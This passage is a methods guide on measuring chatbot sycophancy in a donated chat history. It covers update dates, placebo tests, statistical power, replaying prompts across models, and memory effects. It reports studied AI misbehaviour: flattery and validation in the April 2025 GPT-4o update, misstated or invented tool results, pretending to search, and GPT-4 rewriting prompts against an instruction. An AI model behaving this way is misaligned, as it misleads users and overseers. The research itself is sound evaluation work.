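A jump reflects everything that changed on that date. If the provider replaced the model and rewrote the system prompt on the same day, a single history can't separate their effects. The analyst can still check for causes outside the model by looking at things the model should not affect. A new model can't have influenced the first message the donor sent after it arrived, so the length and topics of her opening messages should stay about the same for the first few days. If they jump, the cause may be a new app layout or an event in her life. Fewer such checks are possible with replies, because a new model can alter almost anything about them. But if an update changed only web search, replies should agree with the donor's plans about as often as before when those plans need no search.

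Staged releases make it unclear which date to use for the change. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied a site that tested an AI feature on some users for about six months before launching it fully. The researchers used the start of testing as the date of the change. They could not have interpreted a jump at the full launch, because it might have come from wider access or from changes to the feature during testing.

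Using the announced date of a model change can hide much of its effect. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked several chatbots to score the same policies twice a day for 30 days, starting on 13 September 2026. Mistral began moving accounts to a new version of its app on 14 September, but Vasilyev's account moved on 27 September. The Mistral chatbot's average confidence in its scores of presidential actions then fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and its comments on those actions became almost three times as long. The change happened in a single step, and the user could not have caused it because only the order of the questions varied. An analyst who used 14 September as the date would have counted 13 days of the old system as new and measured a drop in confidence of about 0.6 points instead of about 1.1.

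The remedy is to leave out every day when the donor could have had either version. This removes about five of the invented donor's scored opportunities if the release takes three days, and about 23 if it takes two weeks.

Leaving out the first days also removes many messages that people send to test a new model. Noshin and colleagues describe ChatGPT users who compare replies from different releases to see whether sycophancy has changed. Zhu and colleagues found that when WildChat users moved to GPT-4, their wording varied about as much as it does when people first start using a chatbot. Those users had chosen GPT-4, so they knew it was new. Someone whose model changed without notice would have less reason to experiment.

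Li (2026) explains a drawback of this remedy in *When Both Sides Adapt*. Dropping early interactions gives more weight to later ones, when users have had time to react to the model. In Li's worked example, two models help people write emails, and each produces a usable draft for 90% of first requests. One writes excellent drafts more often, which encourages people to bring it harder tasks. It is as good as the other model on routine emails and much better on difficult ones, but because it receives more difficult ones, its success rate in the second round is 72%, against 83% for the other model.

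So the analyst should also compare only the replies to opening messages, including those from the first days. The new model can still have some influence on these messages, since the donor remembers earlier conversations when she starts a new one. If the estimate changes a lot when the analyst drops the first week, the donor's tests or her later reactions may be responsible, and reading her messages from that week may show which.

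News coverage can also change what a donor asks. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) measured how Reddit users' views of chatbots changed after new releases. For GPT-5, the changes in roughly the first nine days correlated at 0.78 with those over the full period, so opinions formed quickly. A donor may read that a model flatters people before she has used it much herself. If the model's agreement with her ordinary plans rose before the coverage began, the coverage did not cause the rise. Donors who read the same news but got the update later would make a better comparison, though this requires pooled histories.

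### Placebo dates

Replies from the same week tend to resemble each other. Two weeks of wedding planning could raise agreement in every conversation about the wedding, and the usual formulas would treat each reply as separate evidence. Back-and-forth within a conversation can make this worse. In a simplified model, Li multiplies how strongly the user reacts to replies by how strongly the chatbot reacts to prompts. Longer conversations make the estimate more precise if the product is below 1, but less precise if it is above 1, because small early differences grow.

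A placebo date is one on which nothing is known to have happened. The analyst measures the jump at many such dates and checks how often it is as large as the jump at the real update.

Checking placebo dates can change the conclusion. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, studied whether rewriting some pages of their website brought in more visitors from ChatGPT. For each week, they divided visits to the rewritten pages by visits to the rest of the site. This ratio jumped by a factor of 1.82 at the date of the change. After correcting for similarity between neighbouring weeks, the regression gave a p-value of 0.001, meaning a jump that large would be very unlikely by chance. But about one in six of the placebo dates showed a jump at least as large, which gave a p-value of 0.16. Watanabe and Nakayashiki call their result suggestive,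 not conclusive.

The failure was more obvious in *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025), which found lasting changes in headlines after the release of ChatGPT. Some features of the headlines also changed after the release of several earlier models. One of these, Gopher, was never available to the public through a website, as far as the researchers know. The changes after Gopher's release probably had other causes, so the changes after ChatGPT's release may have too.

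The invented donor has too little data for a proper placebo test. Months four to six, the longest stretch under the old model with no listed change, contain 150 scored opportunities, enough for one placebo comparison of 75 with 75. For a p-value of 0.05, the real jump would have to exceed the jumps at 19 or more placebo dates, and 19 separate comparisons of this size would need 57 months of chats. Overlapping windows would provide more dates, but they would reuse the same replies.

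### Dates chosen after seeing the data

An analyst who searches a history for the largest jump will usually find something. If nothing changed all year and the analyst compares each month with the next, the chance that at least one of the 11 comparisons is significant at the 5% level is about 40%. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) therefore requires an outside reason for the date of a break, such as a software release. Without one, it treats the break only as a sign that something may have changed.

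Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral scores on five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September 2026. Vasilyev had noticed those days in the data, so testing them against the others would have exaggerated the evidence. Vasilyev sensibly compared all the days before 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, with all the days from then on. This put four ordinary days in the "before" group and weakened the contrast, but 11 of the 12 measures still differed significantly. Splitting the data at the release date is not a complete safeguard, since choosing that date because the episode ended there would still involve some hindsight.

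An analyst studying a personal history should set the change dates from the model log before looking at any agreement rates. It also helps to write down beforehand the comparison window, the days to leave out and the behaviour to score. A jump found later on another date can be a reason to reread the release notes, but the same data can't then confirm a model change on that date.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

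OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is unusually informative because the company withdrew it within days. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completed the release |
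| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users had the previous version back, and paying users were due to get it later that day |

According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company believes a combination of training changes caused this, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

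Suppose the agreement rate in a donor's chats rose on 25 April and returned to its old level by 30 April. Gradual user adaptation would explain this poorly, because the donor would have had to start wanting more approval overnight and stop within a week. A slow change in topics or trust would not reverse so quickly either. Doctors use the same logic when they start a treatment, withdraw it and see whether the symptoms return.

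The two-line model does not suit an update that is later reversed. *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis* (2025) assumes that a treatment continues once it has begun. *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy* (2026) studies New Zealand's discount on electric cars, which was introduced and later ended. It fits a separate line to each period and measures the jump at each break. The April update lasted too few days to fit a line, so the analyst should compare the average for those days with the averages before and after.

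Other possible causes can come and go within a week too. The update was fully released and unpatched from Friday to Sunday, and people may bring more personal plans to a chatbot at weekends. Comparing those days with other weekends would test this. News coverage is harder to rule out. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) reports that examples of flattery flooded social media that weekend, and *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) also describes the update as going viral. A curious donor might have tested the chatbot on Sunday and lost interest once OpenAI had restored the old version. If the chatbot already agreed more with ordinary plans on the Friday, before most of the complaints, that would be better evidence that the update was the cause.

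The rollback may not have undone every effect of the update. According to OpenAI's model notes, the same release changed when GPT-4o saved memories, and memories saved that weekend could have influenced later replies. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general. Conversations that began that weekend also still contained the flattering replies. If agreement fell only partway after the rollback, saved memories or these old conversations could be the reason. Looking only at replies to opening messages would remove the effect of the old conversations but not that of memory.

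The restored version was not necessarily neutral either. On the Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the sycophancy, BGR reports. The comparison therefore measures only how much agreement this update added, not how sycophantic GPT-4o was overall.

Users' recollections would not settle the question. One Reddit user quoted by Noshin and colleagues remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and not sycophantic. The user may have meant the restored version or may have misremembered.

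If the invented donor had been using ChatGPT that week, she would have had only about five scored opportunities from Friday to Sunday, or seven including Monday. If she had six and her usual agreement rate was 40%, five or more agreements would be fairly surprising, with a probability of 4% if nothing had changed. Even if the update had raised her rate to 70%, she would have had only a 42% chance of seeing five or more, so she would probably miss a 30-point rise.

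A behaviour that can occur in every reply gives the analyst more data. For example, the short-lived version of o4-mini that OpenAI withdrew in June 2025 was meant to improve the length of replies. Every reply has a length, so even a few days of heavy use could show whether length rose when OpenAI released the version and fell when OpenAI withdrew it.

Repeated reversals are stronger evidence of a model change than a single one. On six days in September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 told Vasilyev that its training data ended in August 2026, instead of its usual answer, January. Its comments were about 16% longer on those days. For one day in the middle of this period, both the answer and the comment length returned to normal, then changed back the next day. A model's description of itself is unreliable, but it is hard to explain why its answer and comment length would change together so often unless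 Anthropic was running a different model or configuration on those days.

### How large a jump the invented donor could detect

The donor's own midpoint change has no reversal, so everything depends on one comparison. Suppose that the true agreement rate is 40% under the old model and 45% under the new one. With 75 independent replies on each side, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 75 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 75) = 0.081, or about 8 points.

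The comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a jump at the usual 5% significance level if the jump is about 2.8 times the standard error, or 23 points. It has only about a 10% chance of detecting the true 5-point jump. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 1,500 scored opportunities on each side of the model change, or 30 months of chats under each model.

| Comparison | Opportunities on each side | Standard error | Jump detectable with 80% power |
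|---|---|---|---|
| Averages in the short window | 75 | 8 points | 23 points |
| The same, without the week on each side of the update | 63 | 9 points | 25 points |
| The same window, opening messages only (if a third of her opportunities are openings) | 25 | 14 points | 39 points |
| A line on each side of the short window | 75 | 16 points | 45 points |
| A line on each side of the whole year | 300 | 8 points | 23 points |

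Fitting lines doubles the standard error because the estimated jump depends on the ends of the lines, where they are least certain. Using the whole year of data brings the standard error back to 8 points, but that year also includes the new system prompt and the introduction of memory.

Comparing averages is therefore better for this donor, although it ignores any trend within the window. The midpoints of the two stretches are about six and a half weeks apart, so a steady trend of 15 points a year would add about 2 points of bias to the estimate, which is small compared with a standard error of 8 points.

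Similarity between replies in the same conversation makes these figures somewhat worse. If each conversation had three scored opportunities with a correlation of 0.2 between them, the standard error would rise to 9.5 points and the detectable jump to 27. Errors by the judge model can also raise the detectable jump. If the judge model scores a true rise of 15 points as 12, as in the earlier example, a true jump would have to be about 28 points to appear as 23, even with independent replies.

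Suppose the chatbot agreed 30 times out of 75 before the update and 34 times out of 75 after it. The difference is about 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −10 to 21. This isn't significant, but it doesn't show that the new model left agreement unchanged. The interval includes both zero and the full 15-point rise in her history, so the new model could explain none of the rise or all of it. The result does make a jump of 25 points or more unlikely.

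A null result can also hide a real effect for reasons other than a small sample. The donor may have started asking for criticism when she noticed the flattery, another change on the same day may have offset the new model's effect, or she may have received the update later than the analyst assumed. An effect that builds slowly, for example because warmer replies encourage her to seek approval, would not appear as a jump.

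A significant result from so few replies also needs caution. With a standard error of 8 points, a measured difference must be about 16 points or more to count as significant. If the true jump were 5 points, any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least three times the true size.

To claim that the update made no important difference, the analyst has to decide beforehand the largest difference that would count as unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. For a limit of 5 points in either direction, the donor would need about 2,000 scored opportunities both before and after the update, which would take more than three years of chats under each model.

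## Replaying old prompts on different models

The invented donor's history has 75 scored opportunities on each side of the update, enough to detect only a very large jump in agreement. To get more information from the same messages, the analyst sends them to both the old and the new model, several times each, and scores the new replies. Because both models answer the same messages, a difference between their agreement rates can't come from a change in what the donor wrote.

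### Four combinations of prompts and models

The full design takes one set of messages from before the update (early) and one from after it (late), and runs each set on both models. All runs should happen on the same day with the same settings. Jahani and colleagues reran DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2 instead of reusing the original images, in case either model had changed since the experiment.

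With the agreement rates from the earlier example, in which the donor increasingly asks for backing, a replay would give:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Early messages | 40% | 45% |
| Late messages | 50% | 55% |

The model effect is the difference between the two models on the same messages, here 5 points in either row. It is the fixed-input effect defined earlier. The prompting effect is the difference between late and early messages on the same model, here 10 points in either column. The interaction is the amount by which the model effect differs between the two sets of messages:

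interaction = (new − old, on late messages) − (new − old, on early messages)

It is zero in this table, so the 15-point rise divides cleanly into 5 points from the model and 10 from her messages.

Replay can't show why her messages changed, so it leaves open how many of those 10 points belong to the update's total effect.

Replay needs far fewer messages than a before-and-after comparison. Running each of her 300 early messages five times on each model would produce 3,000 replies and estimate the model effect with a standard error of at most 1.8 points. That is about enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. A before-and-after comparison would need about 1,500 scored opportunities on each side of the update to have the same chance.

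Extra runs improve the estimate of the prompting effect less, because it compares different messages. If each message nearly always got the same verdict, the standard error of the prompting effect as a measure of her habits would stay near 4 points however often the analyst repeated the runs. Extra runs also don't correct for a judge that makes more errors on one model's replies than on the other's.

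### The image experiment of December 2023

Jahani and colleagues tested image generators that are now old, but they collected data for all four cells. Participants knew that the generator kept no information between attempts, so every prompt was self-contained and easy to replay. The researchers generated ten images per prompt and averaged their similarity to the target picture, as scored by CLIP, a neural network that can compare images.

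The table shows the gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 (baseline) | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The total gain of 0.0164 is modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Replaying the old prompts on the new model produced 0.0084 of it, or 51%, and the adapted prompts added about 0.0079 (the parts don't quite add up to the total because of rounding).

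This calculation changes the model first and the prompts second. In the reverse order, the adapted prompts add only 0.0020 on DALL-E 2 and the change of model then adds 0.0144, so the model's share of the gain rises from 51% to 88%. The 88% is calculated from the published figures and is not reported by Jahani and colleagues. The difference between the two orders is the interaction between model and prompts, 0.0164 − 0.0084 − 0.0020 = 0.0060, or more than a third of the gain.

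An interaction makes sense here, because DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, and extra description helps only if the model can draw what it describes. But the size of the interaction is uncertain. The 0.0020 estimate is not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.56), and that p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.005 to 0.009. At the top of that range, the two orders would give nearly the same answer. The interaction's own interval should be calculated from the individual prompts before anyone relies on it.

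Two details limit how well the 51% figure generalizes, even to other image tasks. The model effect was larger for people who performed worse, so the figure depends on whose prompts the researchers replay. Also, GPT-4 rewrote some of the prompts for DALL-E 3 despite a hidden instruction to leave them alone, so the comparison did not always use identical prompts.

### When the order changes the answer

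Suppose that the donor's old model agreed with 40% of her plans however she phrased them, and that the new one agrees with 40% of plainly stated plans but 65% of those for which she asks for backing. Her history would look exactly as before:

| | Old model, early messages | New model, early messages | Old model, late messages | New model, late messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
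| New example | 40% | 45% | 40% | 55% |

The examples differ only in how the old model answers her late messages. In the new example, the update adds 5 points to her early messages and 15 to her late ones, an interaction of 10 points. The update gets credit for a third of the rise if the model changes first and all of it if the model changes last.

The analyst should use the early-message row to find out what the update did to the kind of message she was already writing, and the late-message row to predict what would happen if the provider brought the old model back today. Bringing it back would lower agreement by 5 points in the earlier example and by 15 in the new one.

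Averaging the two orders assigns half of the interaction to each side, as Kitagawa's method did for topics. In the image experiment, this puts the model's share at 70%. A single figure is fine if the interaction is close to zero and its interval is narrow. If the interaction is large enough to change the conclusion, or too uncertain to rule that out, the analyst should report it separately, along with all four rates. Telling her that the new model agrees more, mainly when she asks it to, is more useful than giving her a percentage that merges the two causes.

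### Replays with text models

Developers now replay real chats to predict how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers cut each ChatGPT conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a newer model reply to what remained (the prefix). A judge model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

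When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the replay had predicted the direction 84% of the time. Its forecasts of the rates for GPT-5.4 varied widely in accuracy. Misstating or inventing the results of tools rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 replies, close to the 198 that the replay had predicted. But encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence, one of the categories closest to sycophancy, rose from 13 to 32 per 100,000, while the replay had predicted 11. Across all 20 categories, the replay did no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

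Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest forecasting errors to differences between the replay set-up and the real product, a problem that matters for personal histories too. They had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own users and compared the result with what GPT-5.4 had done in ChatGPT. The model was the same in both, so the gap came from the set-up. To isolate the effect of the different conversations, they compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users' conversations with its replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's users. Without the set-up's effect, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. With it, the forecast for one behaviour, using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times too low.

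These comparisons measure a prompting effect on the new model, except that the conversations also contain a different model's earlier replies. Analysts don't need the remaining cell, GPT-5.2 answering GPT-5.4's users, for forecasting, but they do need it to estimate the interaction between model and prompts.

Outsiders can run a weaker version with public data. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the results correctly predicted which of two GPT-5 models would misbehave more about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying recent ChatGPT conversations gave rates closer to the real ones, which is a good reason to use a donor's own messages instead of a public collection.

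For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic researchers had newer Claude models continue conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic. People had shared these conversations through a feedback button. In relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

Replaying only a donor's most flattering exchanges, say the top 50, suits a stress test but can mislead an analyst who compares the new model's replies with the recorded ones. Some of the recorded replies were unusually flattering by chance, so even the old model would probably be less flattering on a second try. Running the old model again on the same messages removes this bias.

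### What a replay leaves out

The provider may have retired the old model before the analyst replays a history. The recorded replies can then serve as the old model's answers to the early messages, with one run per message. But there is no substitute for its answers to the late messages, so the analyst can't calculate the interaction or tell the two examples in the last table apart.

Using recorded replies also introduces the set-up errors that Williams and colleagues found. If the new model is unchanged, a simple check is to replay the late messages on it and compare the result with its recorded replies. If the donor's history shows 55% agreement and the replay 50%, the set-up alone produces a 5-point gap, as large as the model effect in the example.

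The system prompt is a likely source of such gaps. Replays usually go through an API, where the app's hidden instructions are missing unless the analyst supplies them. Kirgis and colleagues found that in ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o behaved worse than in the app and GPT-5 behaved better, so an API replay would have exaggerated the difference. The analyst can run the replay once without a system prompt and once with a published or extracted one. If the difference between the models is similar both times, it probably doesn't depend much on the missing instructions.

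Stored memories and tools are also missing, and adding the memories back calls for a separate comparison. A web search today returns different pages from a search last spring, and the donor's uploaded files may be gone. In a test on coding tasks by OpenAI's staff, Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools' output. When the model had the original conversation, the matching version of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services, it produced runs that another model mistook for the real ones 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Without this material, the figure was 11.6%. Someone with only a chat export has little of it, so it is safer to leave out messages that needed a search or a file.

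### First messages or whole conversations

The first message of a conversation is the easiest to replay because it doesn't depend on an earlier reply. But replaying only first messages leaves out exchanges in which the user disagrees with the model. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of those without pushback. If a new model gives in to pushback more easily than the old one, replaying first messages might not show it.

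Later messages often make no sense on their own. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) estimate that a model could answer 36.4% of later messages in real chats without seeing the earlier conversation. Many of the rest depend on a particular reply. For example, one WildChat user asked for references and then complained that the second one wasn't working. Letting the new model write its own reply at each turn doesn't solve this, because in the next recorded message the donor may be arguing against an objection that the new model never raised.

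The analyst can instead keep the recorded conversation as a fixed prefix, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The donor's messages then make sense, but the new model may imitate the old replies. In an earlier post on its users' wellbeing, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 scored at least 70% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1 in fresh simulated conversations. When Opus 4.5 had to continue older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, it corrected course only 10% of the time. Anthropic explains that a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. It also attributes part of the low correction rate to training Opus 4.5 to push back less, so imitation may not fully explain it.

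Imitation lowers the estimated model effect and raises the estimated prompting effect by the same amount. In the first table of this section, suppose that each model shifts 2 points towards the other's rate when it continues the other's conversations. The new model then agrees with 43% of the early messages instead of 45%, and the old one with 52% of the late messages instead of 50%. The model effect shrinks from 5 points to 3, and the prompting effect grows from 10 to 12. The interaction stays at zero, so the analyst couldn't detect the imitation from the four rates.

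Real models don't influence each other so evenly. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write all but the last reply of a conversation and another model write the last. They compared each result with the second model's result when it wrote every reply. On a test of following instructions, 18 of the 72 pairings differed significantly, where chance would produce about four. GPT-5-nano's success rate was 13 points higher when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies, while Claude Haiku 4.5's was about 8 points lower when GPT-5-nano had written them. Models from the same developer also affected each other, with GPT-5-nano gaining about 11 points from GPT-5.2's replies. Agreement may be less affected than instruction-following, but uneven effects like these could create an interaction unrelated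 to the donor's messages.

Researchers have tried to remove the old model's influence, with mixed results:

- Huang and colleagues replaced every earlier reply with a placeholder. New replies stayed on topic about as well but lost some quality. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) points out that this deletes exactly what some follow-up messages refer to.
- One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies worked better for Huang and colleagues, often beating the full text. Their judge rated quality, though, and a summary such as "the assistant supported the plan" could still pull the next reply towards agreement.
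- *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) neutralised earlier replies while keeping the history at its original length. Later behaviour changed, by amounts that varied with the model and the task, so no standard correction is available.
- *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of a conversation and then judge whether it was a test. Their judgements still differed according to which company's model had written the original.

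First messages therefore give the cleaner estimate of the model effect and should be the main result. If a third of the donor's scored opportunities are first messages, running each first message 15 times on each model would match the precision of running every opportunity five times. Replaying fixed prefixes measures only how the new model continues a conversation that the old one began, as happens when a provider moves existing chats to a newer model. If both methods find a similar model effect, imitation is less of a worry.

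### Consent and a minimum protocol

Replaying old prompts sends private text to a company again, and consent to donate a chat history to a university doesn't automatically cover that. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details first. Researchers should tell donors which company will receive which messages, what it may keep, and whether it could train on them. Donors should also be able to refuse the replay and stay in the study. Replaying prompts on a competitor's model needs particular care, because that company may never have had the text.

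Her messages may describe a sister or an ex-husband who hasn't agreed to the replay. Their names can be replaced to protect them, as long as every run uses the same replacements and the messages still make sense.

A minimum protocol has seven steps:

1. Get the donor's consent for each company, and let her take out any message first.
2. Before looking at any replies, choose the early and late messages by a fixed rule. Take them from stretches with no other logged change, and leave out those that needed files or a web search.
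3. Use dated model versions where they exist, and record the system prompt and all settings. Keep memory off.
4. Send each message to both models at least five times on the same day, in random order and in a fresh chat each time.
5. Compare the new model's replays of the late messages with its recorded replies, to measure the error from the set-up.
6. Score the replies from all four cells in one shuffled batch with the model names hidden, and check the judge's errors separately for each model.
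7. Report all four rates and the interaction, with intervals that come from resampling whole conversations. Keep the results from fixed prefixes in a separate table.

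## Isolating the effect of memory and personalisation

The replay protocol keeps memory off, so it can't show how much of the donor's agreement came from what the chatbot had stored about her. To measure that, the analyst keeps the model and the message fixed and changes only the personal context.

### How personal context reaches the model

The provider's software adds text about the user to the model's input, alongside the system prompt and the current conversation, and the reply depends on all of it.

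| Source of the text | What it adds | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Short notes, such as one that the user is vegetarian | Whenever the system or the user adds, edits or deletes a note |
| Past chats | Details that the system looks up in earlier conversations | With every new conversation |
| Custom instructions | The user's own directions about what to know and how to reply | When the user edits them |
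| Tone settings | A preset style | When the user picks another or the provider withdraws one |

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail among these sources. It says ChatGPT looks for past context only when this is likely to improve a reply, so ChatGPT may use different context for two messages sent on the same day. Memory can also change the wording of a web search, which affects the reply through the search results.

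Outsiders know little about how ChatGPT's memory features fit together. When OpenAI introduced the use of past chats, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out enhanced memory for ChatGPT* noted that the company had not clearly explained how this worked alongside saved memories. OpenAI also keeps revising the system. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026 after one upgrade. An old note asking for encouragement could therefore start to affect replies more, even if the user never changed it.

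Saved memories and past chats build up with use, so their effect can grow slowly while the model's weights stay the same. Suppose the invented donor's saved memories contain only her job title at the start of month nine. By month twelve, they also include that she is leaving her husband and finds criticism hard to take. The model may now reply more gently to the same typed plan. Another user of the same model, whose saved memories include a request for blunt feedback, could get increasingly blunt replies over the same months.

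### Whether memory counts as the model or the user

Suppose Model B agrees with 45% of a fixed set of the donor's plans when the memory store is empty and with 57% when the store holds her month-twelve notes. Whether this 12-point increase counts as an effect of the model or of the user depends on which effect the analyst is estimating.

The personalisation effect is 12 points, none of which count towards the update's fixed-input effect. But if the notes Model A would have kept had raised agreement by only 7 points, the other 5 would count towards the update's total effect.

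The donor supplied the facts, but the system may have selected which ones to keep, so neither "model" nor "user" is a complete answer. Telling her that the chatbot agrees more when it has her saved notes is more useful, because she can edit or delete them.

### Two weeks of real chats from 38 students

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with real personal context in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 US college students asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini their ordinary text questions, sending an average of 90 messages each.

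The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chats, and with a memory profile that a language model had distilled from those chats. In a fourth condition, the model got unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length. A reply counted as agreement sycophancy if it gave no hint that the person asking had done something wrong.

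| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with the student's chats | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the full conversations did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may matter more than the content. They could have tested this by giving the same instruction with an empty profile or with another user's profile.

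Some of the effect had nothing to do with the students, since synthetic conversations with no personal details raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because that model produced gibberish with 38% of the students' chats and 55% of the synthetic ones, and the researchers excluded those cases.

The changes in the table are also less certain than you would expect with 38 participants. The regression has separate terms for men and for liberals, so as written, its main estimate describes the eight students who were neither. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or politics, so it is reasonable to apply the figures to everyone, but a sample this small could easily miss such differences.

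The study's other measure, perspective sycophancy, is how closely a reply mirrors the user's viewpoint. Students rated how well explanations of policies on ten political topics matched their own views, on a four-point scale. Adding their chats made no significant difference on average for either of the two models tested. But the match was closer when the model could guess a student's politics from the chats. Each step up a five-step scale of accuracy went with a rating 0.20 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini. Agreement with personal plans was not linked to how well the model understood the student. An analyst studying political slant should therefore look for notes that reveal the donor's views, while for agreement the presence of a profile may matter more than its accuracy.

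### How memory systems lose the correction

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, offer another reason why a short note can have more influence than a whole conversation. They simulated conversations in which a user voices a misconception, then asked a model a related question with one right answer. The model received the earlier conversation in full, or only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had extracted from it. Their benchmark, MIST, counts how often a model that was right without any context switches to the user's wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

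| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

For the moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 notes, about 47 tokens (words or pieces of words). The notes tended to include the user's claim but omit the assistant's objection. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism.

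Bensal and colleagues also varied the notes and the wording of the prompt separately. Using extracted notes instead of the conversation multiplied sycophancy by 2.38 on science questions and 1.55 on moral questions. Using a prompt written for memories multiplied it by 1.84 and 1.31, respectively. So the wording of the prompt probably explains part, but not all, of the gap that Jain and colleagues found.

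These rates are close to a worst case, because every stored conversation contained a mistake directly relevant to the next question, whereas most of a real user's notes are irrelevant to most of her messages. But when the stored belief was correct, the same systems fixed 72% to 87% of the models' wrong answers on moral questions. A rise in agreement after memory is turned on may therefore include some replies that have become more accurate.

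### A matched profile or any personal conversation

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the effect of having the right person's profile from the effect of having any personal material. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented people and ran them on 14 models. Each message contained a claim labelled in advance for how much agreement it deserved. They measured inappropriate agreement, meaning that the reply failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged.

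| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The person's own one-paragraph profile | +6.97 points |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about science, maths and coding | −1.45 |
| A long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Own profile, then the long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Own profile, then the person's own long conversation | +3.53 |

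A paragraph written like a user profile had little effect by itself, so the profile's match to the user mattered. But personal conversation raised agreement even when it came from a different person. The long technical conversation slightly lowered agreement, whereas Jain and colleagues found that impersonal context raised it in some models. The two studies share only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used different filler and tests, so an analyst shouldn't assume that context length is harmless.

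Individual models also varied widely around the average. The person's own profile added 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Because the effect depends so much on the model, researchers cannot subtract a single published figure from a donor's trend.

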